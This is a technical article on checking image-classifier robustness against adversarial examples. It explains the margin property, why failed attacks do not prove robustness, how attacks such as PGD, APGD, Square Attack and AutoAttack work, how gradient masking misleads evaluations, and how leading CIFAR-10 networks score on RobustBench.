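# Checking Neural Network Robustness by Search, and the Adversarial Regions That Search Cannot Reach

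## What a robustness check asks, and what a failed search shows

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". A neural network classifier takes the input as a list of d numbers (for a photograph, its pixel values), computes a score for each class, and returns the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network, called weights, until the correct class gets the highest score for most of a large set of labelled examples.

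A network can do well on a set of examples and still fail on inputs that differ from them very slightly. An adversarial example is an input chosen to make a network fail, usually a small change to an input that the network handles correctly. Brau, Piras and colleagues write in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) that the change can be too small to see on a display or hear through a loudspeaker. Finding an adversarial example takes fairly little computation, but random disturbances of the same size rarely produce one. Robustness is the ability to tolerate such changes. It matters even where nobody intends harm, because it is reasonable to ask how any system that must not fail handles the worst small disturbance.

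### The property

A program can check robustness using two quantities. The first is the margin at an input, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If "cat" is correct and scores 4.1, and the runner-up "dog" scores 3.0, the margin is 1.1. The network fails wherever the margin is zero or below.

The perturbation ball around an input x is the set of all inputs within a distance ε of x, under a stated norm, meaning a stated way of measuring distance. The maximum norm measures the largest change in any single coordinate. Under it the ball is a box: each pixel may move up or down by at most ε, independently of the others. Writing m for the margin, the property is then

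m(x′) > 0 for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) express this as a minimisation problem, which is to find the smallest margin anywhere in the ball and check whether it exceeds zero. If it does, the correct class has the highest score throughout the ball. Brau and colleagues define robustness a little differently, as the label staying the same throughout the ball. By that definition, a network that gives the same wrong label at x and everywhere else in the ball counts as robust there. The margin definition excludes this case because it requires the correct class to have the highest score.

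Researchers use balls because a robustness check needs a correct class, and an arbitrary array of pixels has no label. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) describes the usual method, which is to take a test image with a known label, assume that every input close to it deserves the same label, and make ε as large as that assumption allows. It calls the result a toy game, useful for research because it is clear and difficult.

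A counterexample is an input inside the ball that violates the property. A connected set of counterexamples is an adversarial region.

### Testing, verification and the missing premise

An attack is an algorithm that searches the ball for a counterexample, typically by changing the input step by step to reduce the margin. A counterexample disproves the property, however the attack found it, because anyone can run the network on it and see the wrong label. If the attack fails, it has evaluated only a finite number of points, but the property concerns every point in the ball. A stronger attack might still succeed in the same ball, as *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) points out.

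In their 2017 essay *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, Goodfellow and Papernot distinguished testing from verification, as software engineers do. Testing means running the system under several conditions and watching for defects. Verification means giving a convincing argument that no defect will appear across a very wide range of conditions, including those nobody has run. They quoted the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who said that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." A test that finds n failing inputs shows that at least n exist, but a security guarantee needs an upper limit on how many exist.

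Random testing is the weakest form of search. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) consider a system that fails once in a billion trials. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. An attack does much better than chance when it works, but an attack that finds nothing still doesn't show that there are no failures. The paper calls robustness a "negative goal", meaning that no attack may succeed, including those nobody has tried.

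A failed attack can still count as evidence, but how much depends on a question that Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) raise in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*: if the network did have adversarial inputs, would this evaluation detect them? Suppose that, before any search, a ball has a 50% chance of containing a counterexample. If the attack finds existing counterexamples 99 times in 100, its failure lowers that probability to about 1%. If it finds them once in a thousand times, its failure leaves the probability at almost exactly 50%, even though the search log looks the same.

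Heuristic verification judges a network robust without proving that no failure exists, either because a search found none or because a check that rests on unproved assumptions found none. The second kind is easy to overlook because the program may be called a verifier. Goodfellow and Papernot describe an early system that, to handle large image classifiers, had to assume that only a subset of the network's internal units mattered for each input. It could miss a counterexample that depended on one of the ignored units. A sound verifier, by contrast, returns "robust" only when no counterexample exists, and a complete one also settles every case if it has enough time.

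Their essay did not quite follow its own rule. It introduced CleverHans, a software library of standard attacks, and claimed that high accuracy against one of them "conclusively shows that the defense is strong". That claim went too far, as Uesato and colleagues showed the next year by running stronger searches on several networks that had seemed robust. One defence, which cleaned up each image before classifying it, fell from 75% accuracy under the original attack to 0%. Another fell from 75% to below 10%. For a network trained on adversarial examples, they could report only that its true accuracy under attack was below the 47% first measured. The original percentages gave no indication that this network would differ from the other two.

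Goodfellow and Papernot also asked which inputs the check should cover. A developer may care only about naturally occurring inputs, or may want guarantees for arbitrary and degenerate ones. Many compilers have undefined behaviour on some inputs, and engineers accept this. An input is in-distribution if the process that produced the training data could plausibly produce it, and out-of-distribution if that process would almost never do so. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) formally treats out-of-distribution inputs as draws from a second distribution that appears only at test time.

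Goodfellow and Papernot give two reasons why checking balls around test images provides only partial coverage. First, nobody can list in advance all the natural inputs around which the label should stay constant. Second, the ball is somewhat arbitrary, because the true region of constant label is presumably larger and less regular than a small box. Even a proof for every ball around every test image would therefore leave most of the input space unexamined.

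### Robust accuracy and its bracket

Robust accuracy gathers the answers for many inputs into one number. It is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have no counterexample in their perturbation ball. Computing it exactly is usually out of the question, but there is a way to enclose it:

certified share ≤ robust accuracy ≤ share that survives attack.

The certified share counts the correctly classified inputs for which a sound verifier has proved the property. These inputs are all robust, but the verifier may have missed others. The surviving share counts the correctly classified inputs for which the attack found no counterexample. It includes every robust input, and possibly some whose counterexamples the attack missed. The certified share therefore cannot exceed the surviving share, provided both refer to the same test inputs, norm and ε. *Enhancing Certified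 Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) uses this ordering to check its own results, since a certified share above the surviving share would mean an error in the certification.

The bracket can be narrow, or so wide that it is nearly useless. Melis and colleagues trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The "teacher" learned from adversarial examples alone. The "student" learned from the teacher and from a training term that rewards being easy to verify. They ran AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, and a complete verifier on both networks.

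| Network of Melis and colleagues | ε | Correct, no perturbation | Survives attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| Student | 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| Teacher | 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| Student | 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

At ε = 2/255, the student's robust accuracy on these images is between 65.08% and 68.39%, with only 3.31% of the images undecided. The teacher's has no useful lower bound and could be anywhere from about 0% to 72.41%. The teacher may well be more robust than the student, but it may also be much less robust, and we can't tell which from these figures.

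The teacher's "about 0%" means that the verifier proved none of the first ten images robust within a limit of 1,000 seconds, so it reflects the verifier and its time limit as much as the network. The same holds for low certified figures in general. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) notes that a verifier that works with loose approximations fails to certify inputs that are in fact robust. The certified share can also drop because the evaluation uses a different kind of bound from the one used in training. A better attack can therefore lower the upper end of the bracket, and a better verifier can raise the lower end, without any change to the network.

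### The flat-margin example

A small artificial network shows how an attack can fail while counterexamples exist. It has two classes. The wrong class always scores 0, so the margin is just the score of the correct class. Take the input at the origin and ε = 0.1 under the maximum norm, so that the ball is the box [−0.1, 0.1]^d. On this box let the margin be

m(x) = 1 − 100 × max(0, 0.02 − maxᵢ |xᵢ − 0.07|).

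A few layers of standard network units can compute this function exactly.

When every coordinate equals 0.07, maxᵢ |xᵢ − 0.07| is 0 and the margin is 1 − 100 × 0.02 = −1. As this maximum grows, the margin rises by 1 for every 0.01, reaching 0 at 0.01 and 1 at 0.02, and then stays at 1. The counterexamples therefore form a cube of side 0.02 inside a box of side 0.2. They take up a tenth of the box along each axis and 10^−d of its volume. The slope around them extends to a cube of side 0.04, which takes up a fifth of the box along each axis and 5^−d of its volume.

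An attack that follows the gradient, the direction in which the margin changes fastest, reaches a counterexample by small downhill steps if it starts on the slope, but everywhere else the gradient is exactly zero and the attack never moves. In two dimensions, one random start in 25 lands on the slope, so the attack soon succeeds. In ten dimensions, only one in 5^10 (9,765,625) does, so the attack needs about ten million random starts on average, and a thousand starts have about a 0.01% chance of succeeding. For an input with 3,072 numbers, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, the average number of starts needed has more than 2,000 digits.

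In ten dimensions, random sampling without the gradient would need about ten billion tries, a thousand times as many as a search that uses it. But the gradient helps only once a search has started near the fault.

The example follows a standard argument in optimisation theory. Benning (2025), in *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization*, imagines a search that finds the same value and a zero gradient at every point it tries. If those points leave a large enough gap, the function could dip inside it without contradicting anything the search found. In the worst case, the number of evaluations must grow exponentially with the dimension, and no method does much better than a plain grid.

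A search can become a proof if there is a known limit on how fast the margin can change. Suppose that limit is 100 per unit of distance. Then a margin of 1 at one point guarantees a positive margin at every distance below 0.01 from it. A grid with 11 points along each axis covers the whole box with cubes of half-width just over 0.009, so a margin of 1 at every grid point would prove the property. In ten dimensions that takes 11^10 evaluations, about 26 billion. On the flat-margin network, some of those points would fall into the dip and reveal it. The slope limit applied only at the centre guarantees a radius of just 0.01, while the nearest counterexample is 0.06 away.

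Benning calls these worst-case functions adversarially chosen and considers a randomly selected function unlikely to behave this way. Fourati, Kharrat and colleagues (2025), in *Every Call is Precious*, likewise say that such spiky functions, nearly constant over most of their domain, have "limited practical relevance". Both judgements concern optimisation in general, and neither is based on measurements of trained classifiers. The flat-margin example proves that a search can find nothing when a real fault exists, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

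Flat margins arise in practice through gradient masking, a property of a network that makes its gradients useless to an attack without removing the counterexamples. Goodfellow and Papernot's *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* gives the simplest case, a network that outputs only its chosen label and not the scores. A tiny change to the input then leaves the output unchanged, yet every input that fooled the network before still fools it. An attacker can often get round this by training a second, smooth network to imitate the first and attacking the second. Even this would fail against the flat-margin network, unless one of the queries used to train the second network happened to land in the dip.

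### Four senses of "unreachable"

When people call a counterexample unreachable they may mean any of four things, and the consequences differ.

A fault may be unreachable to one algorithm, in which case the remedy is to use a different attack. Gradient descent from the centre of the flat-margin box will never find the fault, however long it runs, while a person who reads the formula finds it at once. Uesato and colleagues call this kind of gap "obscurity to an adversary" and measure it as the network's true worst-case loss within the balls, averaged over the data, minus the loss that a particular attack produces.

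A region may be unreachable at a given budget. Random restarts eventually find the ten-dimensional fault, and thirty million of them succeed with a probability of about 95%. Whether the region counts as reachable therefore depends on how many restarts are run, and calling it unreachable means little unless both the search and the budget are stated. Without qualification, "unreachable" is best kept for this case, in which the region exists but a stated search at a stated budget will almost surely not find it.

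A much stronger claim is that no efficient algorithm can find the fault, where "efficient" means that the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The flat-margin fault falls far short of this standard, because inspecting the weights reveals it. Constructions that meet the standard rely on cryptography. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) describes one that attaches a short digital signature to every input and has the classifier reject any input whose signature does not match. An attacker who alters the content must then forge a signature. Exhaustive search can do this, so small adversarial perturbations exist, but no polynomial-time attacker can find them unless the signature scheme is broken. In a second version, the classifier cannot reject inputs and must return one of two labels. An efficient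 attacker almost never succeeds against this version, while an attacker with unlimited computation succeeds about half the time.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, use signatures the other way round. A dishonest trainer adds a hidden check to a finished classifier, so that anyone with the key can change the output for any input by slightly altering that input. Someone without the key, who can only submit inputs and read the answers, cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. If the original had no counterexamples, that person cannot feasibly find any of the altered classifier's counterexamples.

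The limit to submitting inputs matters because the same paper's other constructions, which stay undetectable even to someone who can read all the weights, don't guarantee that adversarial examples are hard to find. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that in one of these constructions an outsider can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples than the backdoor itself provides. Their own result on unfindability does hold against someone who can read the weights, under standard cryptographic assumptions. It covers networks with a fixed random first layer that compresses the input, even when nobody has planted a backdoor. However, it concerns pairs of different inputs, possibly far apart, to which the network gives unusually similar outputs, rather than small perturbations that change a label. Garg and colleagues leave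 open whether ordinary image classifiers contain small-perturbation counterexamples that no efficient algorithm can find.

Finally, a counterexample may be unreachable because no camera, sensor or attacker could ever supply it, even if the search finds it easily. If the first two coordinates of every real input to the flat-margin network had opposite signs, no real input could fall into the dip, where all coordinates are close to 0.07. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, sort attackers by what they can supply. Some must supply an input that nobody can distinguish from the original. Others need only preserve its content, avoid looking suspicious, or include a certain kind of content, and some face no constraint. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen,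 since the viewers do not mind. Such an input lies far outside any small ball around the original frame. A check of the ball can therefore report failures that no real input will ever trigger, and can also pass a network that a cropped video defeats.

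## Running the search: methods, settings and cost

A tester usually starts with the attack that needs the least compute, then runs stronger ones on the images where it fails. Most attacks change the input to increase the loss, a number that rises as the network gets closer to a mistake. Calculating the loss takes one forward pass through the network. A backward pass then gives the gradient, which is how fast the loss changes with each input number. Counting passes measures an attack's compute in a way that doesn't depend on the hardware.

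### From one gradient step to many

The fast gradient sign method takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

Here L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient, and "sign" replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, 0 or −1. So every input number with a nonzero gradient moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss.

If the margin were exactly linear inside the ball, this step would find its lowest point there. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input numbers. Suppose that ε is 8/255 and that the margin has a slope of 0.05, up or down, along each input. The step then lowers the margin by 3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255, or about 4.8. A step of the same size with random signs typically changes the margin by only about 0.09, because most of the contributions cancel. This is why random disturbances so rarely fool a network that a gradient step fools easily.

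Real networks are not linear, and a single step often fails to find an adversarial example. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016), Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues tried the one-step attack on 500 images from MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. With pixel values from 0 to 1, it fooled the network on 17.5% of the images at ε = 0.1, 70.9% at 0.2 and 97.2% at 0.4. Training a network to resist the one-step attack can also leave it defenceless against multi-step attacks. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), one such network classified 84.89% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 images correctly, but its accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 was 0%.

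Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Olivier and Raj (2023), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, write each step in two parts. With δ for the current perturbation and η for the step size, the first part is

δ′ = δ + η · sign(∇L(x + δ)).

The second part is the projection, which brings δ′ back into the ball if it is outside. Under the maximum norm, the projection clips every entry to the range from −ε to ε. Under the Euclidean norm, it scales δ′ down to length ε if it is longer. With ε = 0.1, for example, the perturbation (0.12, 0.09) has length 0.15 and becomes (0.08, 0.06). For images, the search also clips the perturbed pixel values to their valid range.

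PGD can start at the original image or at a random point in the ball. A tester can also run it from several random points and count the image as broken if any run succeeds. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), Madry and colleagues argued that PGD with random restarts comes close to the strongest attack that uses only gradients, which made it the standard reference under the maximum norm. The result depends heavily on the settings. One network in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* kept 51.31% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack.

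### Two steps by hand

A network with two inputs is enough to show what the extra steps add. Let x₁ and x₂ be the changes from the original input, so that the search starts at (0, 0), and let ε = 0.1. The network has one hidden unit,

h = max(0, x₂ − 2x₁ − 0.05).

The correct class scores 0.5 + 2x₁ + x₂ and the wrong class scores 3h, so the margin is 0.5 + 2x₁ + x₂ − 3h. With two classes, raising any of the usual losses is the same as lowering the margin, so the attack moves against the margin's gradient. The step size is 0.06.

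| Stage | Point | h | Margin | Gradient of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.50 | (2, 1) |
| After step 1 | (−0.06, −0.06) | 0.01 | 0.29 | (8, −2) |
| Step 2, before projection | (−0.12, 0) | – | – | – |
| After step 2 | (−0.10, 0) | 0.15 | −0.15 | (8, −2) |

At the start the hidden unit is off, and the first gradient step lowers both inputs. This turns the unit on and reverses the slope along x₂, so the second step lowers x₁ and raises x₂. That step takes x₁ outside the box, the projection moves it back to −0.10, and the resulting point is a counterexample.

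The fast gradient sign method uses only the gradient at the starting point. It goes straight to the corner (−0.1, −0.1), where the margin is 0.05, and finds no failure, even though counterexamples fill a triangle covering nearly a tenth of the box.

### Choosing the loss

The traditional loss is the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. To get probabilities, the network raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. This loss works poorly when p is very close to 1, because the gradient almost vanishes.

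Suppose a network gives an image scores of 4.1 for the correct class "cat", 3.0 for "dog" and 1.9 for "truck". The probability of "cat" is about 0.69, and the gradient is useful. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves every decision of the network the same, but the probability of "dog" falls to about 10^−48. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, so the gradient becomes exactly zero and PGD stops moving, which is one form of gradient masking.

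The Carlini-Wagner loss is the margin with its sign reversed, so it is −1.1 for the original cat image. It doesn't flatten out as the network becomes more confident, but it still depends on the scale of the scores. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, note that extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradients. Their alternative, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), divides the Carlini-Wagner loss by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. For the cat image this is −1.1/2.2 = −0.5, and multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change it.

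The choice of loss can matter a great deal. On one CIFAR-10 network with 81.30% ordinary accuracy, Croce and Hein's cross-entropy attack reduced accuracy to 79.67%, while their DLR attack, run once against each wrong class, reduced it to 41.16%. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, found smaller but still substantial differences among more recent networks. Against one of the leading CIFAR-10 defences, PGD left 74.96% accuracy with the cross-entropy loss and 69.52% with the Carlini-Wagner loss. But cross-entropy did slightly better than DLR on a leading network for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

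Xie and colleagues propose a loss equal to the highest wrong-class probability minus the correct-class probability. With PGD, this loss lowered measured accuracy by 0.03 to 1.43 points more than the best of the three older losses on most of the networks they tested, and by up to 1.56 points more on a few. However, its gradient also vanishes when the correct-class probability is close to 1, so it does not solve the problem in the rescaled cat example.

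### Step size, restarts and targets

With a fixed step size, PGD's loss usually stops rising after a few steps. Croce and Hein therefore warn against judging an attack by its number of steps. Their variant, Auto-PGD (APGD), doesn't require the user to choose a step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, the full width of the ball, and shortens them when progress slows.

In a run of 100 steps, Auto-PGD checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, it returns to the best point found so far. Each move combines three quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous move, which helps the search get past small bumps in the loss.

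Croce and Hein compared APGD with ordinary PGD on 43 networks. With cross-entropy loss, the fixed-step version of PGD that most often did best reduced average accuracy to 54.84%, and APGD reduced it to 54.00%. With DLR loss, the figures were 50.47% and 48.53%. The adaptive steps helped, but switching APGD from cross-entropy to DLR lowered accuracy far more, by 5.47 points.

Restarts help when the result of a search depends on where it begins, but using them to make up for other weaknesses takes a lot of computation. The developers' own evaluation of one CIFAR-10 defence used a PGD variant with 180 restarts of 200 steps, or 36,000 steps for each image that survived, and gave a robust accuracy of 52.81%. AutoAttack gave 52.84% with a small fraction of the computation.

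A targeted run aims at one wrong class. An ordinary run tends to follow whichever wrong class scores highest at the time, and may get stuck if that class has no counterexamples nearby. Croce and Hein compared five ordinary DLR runs with nine targeted ones, each aimed at one of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. On CIFAR and ImageNet, the targeted runs found more failures for 35 of 36 networks, in one case lowering the measured accuracy from 49.40% to 37.54%. The comparison overstates the benefit of targeting because it used more targeted runs than ordinary ones. On MNIST, the targeted runs usually did worse. Nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but fewer than 1% of them on ImageNet.

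### Searching without gradients

Some attacks use only the network's outputs. Square Attack picks a random square patch of the image, moves the pixels in it to the edge of the allowed range, and keeps the change if the scores move towards a mistake. It needs only forward passes, so a vanishing gradient doesn't stop it.

On most of the CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested, Square Attack found fewer failures than the gradient attacks. On all nine MNIST networks, it did at least as well as every other attack in their suite. It also did best on a CIFAR-10 network whose hidden layers keep only their largest values, which makes the output jump as the input changes. That network's accuracy fell from 79.28% on unperturbed images to 32.34% under targeted APGD and 20.44% under Square Attack. A later evaluation with 30 restarts of Square Attack and one restart of APGD lowered its accuracy to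 7.40%, according to RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers.

Decision-based attacks need even less information, since they use only the label that the network returns. They typically start with an input that already gets the wrong label, often far from the original, and move it closer while the label stays wrong. On the two-input network, the point (−0.3, 0.3) lies well outside the ball and gets the wrong label. Halving its distance from the origin gives (−0.15, 0.15), which still gets the wrong label, and halving again gives (−0.075, 0.075), which is a counterexample inside the ball. This method can test a network that doesn't return scores, but it needs many more queries in high dimensions than in this example.

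Neither method solves the flat-margin example. Under the maximum norm, Square Attack tries the corners of the box, where every coordinate is 0.1 or −0.1. The dip lies around 0.07 and its slope ends at 0.09, so every corner has a margin of 1. Olivier and Raj note that PGD, too, nearly always uses its whole perturbation budget. A decision-based attack would need a misclassified starting point with an unbroken path of misclassified points into the dip.

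### AutoAttack and the cost of a test set

Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence with fixed settings. The table gives the computation needed for an image on which all four attacks fail.

| Attack | What it does | Runs | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Searches the ball for any wrong class | 1 run of 100 steps | 200 |
| Targeted APGD with DLR | Aims at one wrong class at a time | 9 runs of 100 steps | 1,800 |
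| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches the target class | 9 runs of 100 steps | at least 1,800 |
| Square Attack | Tries random patches without a gradient | 1 run of 5,000 queries | 5,000 |

FAB treats the boundary between the correct class and the target class as flat near the current point, and moves towards the nearest point on it. It therefore searches for a small perturbation, while APGD can use the full radius of the ball.

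An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. This protects against relying on a single method that can fail badly. On one CIFAR-10 network, APGD with the cross-entropy loss left accuracy at 89.48%, while targeted APGD reduced it to 0%. For 48 of 49 networks, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the developers had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight.

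An image that survives the attack requires at least 8,800 passes, but one that fails early takes far fewer. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, measured an average of 6,687 passes per image on a network with 67.8% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and 192 on one with 0%. For the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images, this comes to about 67 million passes for the first network and 1.9 million for the second. For the same images, the fast gradient sign method needs 20,000 passes to produce its perturbed images, and a single 100-step run of PGD needs at most two million.

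Testers sometimes reduce computation by using fewer images or attacks. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a quarter of the test images and left out FAB, an attack that had been ineffective against the networks it tested. Its accuracies were about half a percentage point higher than RobustBench's. This difference matters little when comparing networks tested the same way, but it can change a network's apparent rank on the leaderboard. With 2,500 images and an accuracy near 70%, the choice of images alone gives a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points.

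### Searching the whole ball

Even ten thousand passes examine very few of the points in a ball. As in the flat-margin example, a grid of points can show whether the ball contains a failure if there is a known limit on how fast the margin changes. If that limit, called the Lipschitz constant, is L, then no failure is closer than m/L to a point with margin m.

With ε = 0.1 and m/L = 0.01 under the maximum norm, the ball is a box 0.2 wide and each grid point covers a box 0.02 wide, so ten points cover each axis. (Strictly, the margin could still be zero where two of the small boxes meet, which is why the grid in the previous section had 11 points along each axis.) A network with two inputs needs 10² = 100 points, and one that takes 784-pixel MNIST images needs 10^784. A computer that tested a trillion points per second for a trillion years would test fewer than 10^32.

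Exhaustive search is impractical even though the number of possible digital images is finite. At ε = 8/255, each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, so the ball around the image contains up to 17^3,072 images, or about 10^3,780.

Huang and colleagues tried to make exhaustive search manageable by choosing which changes to test. Their program, DLV, works as follows:

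1. It takes a region around the image, or around the values that the image produces in one of the network's hidden layers.
2. It selects some of those values and a fixed step for each. A "manipulation" raises or lowers one or more values by their steps.
3. It applies manipulations repeatedly, in every possible combination, until they leave the region, and checks the network's label at each point.
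4. If the label never changes, it moves to the next layer and chooses new steps there, small enough to break each earlier manipulation into a series of finer ones.

When the program finds a failure in a hidden layer, it looks for an input that would produce those hidden values and discards the failure if there is none. To save work, it divides the selected values into groups and assumes that the groups act independently. Forty values with two settings each have about 1.1 trillion combinations, but four groups of ten have only 4,096 in total.

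The guarantee applies to the chosen manipulations. Huang and colleagues prove that it extends to the whole region if the manipulations are minimal, meaning that no point partway through one has a label that differs from the labels at both ends, but they acknowledge that finding such manipulations is impractical. Refining the steps from layer to layer makes the search less likely to miss a failure, but it can still miss one.

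In the DLV paper's two-input example, the region extends one unit in each direction from the point (3.59, 1.11). DLV tested nine points at the input layer and found the same label at all of them, although the region contained points with another label. It found the label change only after moving to the first hidden layer.

The flat-margin example with two inputs has the same problem. Steps of 0.05 from the centre give 25 points in the box, and the margin is 1 at all of them, so nothing in the results shows that the steps are too large. With steps of 0.02, the search reaches (0.06, 0.06), where the margin is zero, and finds the fault.

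For large networks the program also leaves most hidden values unchanged. In one ImageNet test it considered 20,000 of the 3,211,264 values in the second layer and reported a street sign as safe. Goodfellow and Papernot's objection to checks that ignore part of a network therefore applies.

A comparison on 500 MNIST images suggests that such misses are common when DLV uses a quick search that tries changes in a single order. Limited to 75 values in the first hidden layer, this search found an adversarial example for 52.3% of the images. Another attack, which changes a few influential pixels at a time, found one for 92%, and its changes were smaller on average. At least 39.7% of the images therefore had an adversarial example that DLV did not find, although some of these examples may have been outside the region it searched. Exact verifiers prove the property for whole parts of the ball instead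 of testing points one by one, and they divide those parts further where necessary.

### Current standings and newer attacks

Most published robustness figures still come from attacks. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the standard tool behind RobustBench. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli also use it in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), and treat the result as an upper bound on robust accuracy.

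These were the five leading CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench at ε = 8/255 in spring 2026. WideResNet is a family of image classifiers, and the numbers in each name give the network's depth and width.

| Rank | Network | Correct, no perturbation | Survives AutoAttack | Survives best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| 2 | The same network with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
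| 3 | WideResNet-82-8 | 93.11% | 71.59% | 71.59% |
| 4 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| 5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 70.69% |

The first and third networks come from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, in which Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues studied how robustness grows with network size and with the amount and quality of the training data. Both were trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed Bartoldson and colleagues' network in first place.

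Newer general-purpose attacks have lowered such accuracy figures only slightly under the maximum norm. Xie and colleagues combined an attack based on their probability loss with targeted APGD. On ten leading CIFAR-10 networks, the combination gave accuracy figures 0.02 to 0.15 points lower than AutoAttack's, in about a quarter of the time. Using 17 attacks together lowered AutoAttack's figure by less than 0.2 points on nine of the networks and by 0.99 points on the other. On the RobustBench list for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, an attack called MALT lowers the top-ranked network's accuracy from 42.67% to 42.66%.

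The 2026 attack suites of Scionis and colleagues show larger gains under other norms. The researchers used 17 networks to choose combinations of attacks, then tested them on 13 others. With 12,000 passes per image, their suites lowered measured accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack under the Euclidean norm, and by 0.6 points more under the norm that adds up the sizes of all the changes. Under the maximum norm, their suite did 0.2 points worse on average. The largest gain among the test networks was on an ImageNet network under the Euclidean norm, where measured accuracy fell from 20.3% to 15.5%.

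These suites look for the smallest perturbation that causes a failure, so one run gives an estimate of robust accuracy at every ε. This is useful because networks can rank differently at different values of ε. More passes can only lower a network's estimated accuracy, so a run can stop early to save computation if a new network already does worse than an established one after 4,000 passes per image.

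The small gains under the maximum norm suggest that AutoAttack finds nearly everything that similar attacks can find on these networks. They are weaker evidence for networks with unusual components. The second-ranked network uses MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a network's internal values. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an APGD attack that replaced MeanSparse with a smoother substitute when calculating gradients lowered this to 73.10%. The same approach lowered another MeanSparse network's score from 72.08% to 68.94%. The sixteenth-ranked network, which includes a component based on differential equations, fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when RobustBench also tried adversarial examples made for the ordinary network it was built from.

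## Telling a weak search from a robust network

Testers have several ways to tell whether an attack failed because the network is robust or because the attack was weak. Most can expose a weak attack but can't confirm that a network is robust.

### Gradient masking

Defences are changes to a network that are meant to make it robust. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) described three forms of gradient masking in published defences.

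Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, either because part of the network is not smooth or because of numerical errors. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a value of 0.68 becomes 1111110000 because it exceeds 0.1 through 0.6. The code stays the same until the value passes 0.7, so the gradient is zero. Yet at ε = 0.031 an attack can raise the pixel to 0.711 and change the code. Athalye and colleagues calculated the network's output exactly but used a smooth substitute for the encoding when calculating the gradient. On CIFAR-10, their attack reduced accuracy to 0%, compared with 50% under the developers' attack. The attacks that lowered the MeanSparse scores on RobustBench also used a smooth substitute to calculate gradients.

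Random gradients come from networks that make random choices each time they run. One defence resized every image by a random amount and added a random border, so a gradient calculated for one set of choices could be wrong for the next. Averaging the gradient over many random choices at every step solves this problem. The defence's developers had dismissed an attack over many more random choices as "computationally impossible". Their strongest attack left the network with 32.8% accuracy, and averaging reduced that to 0%.

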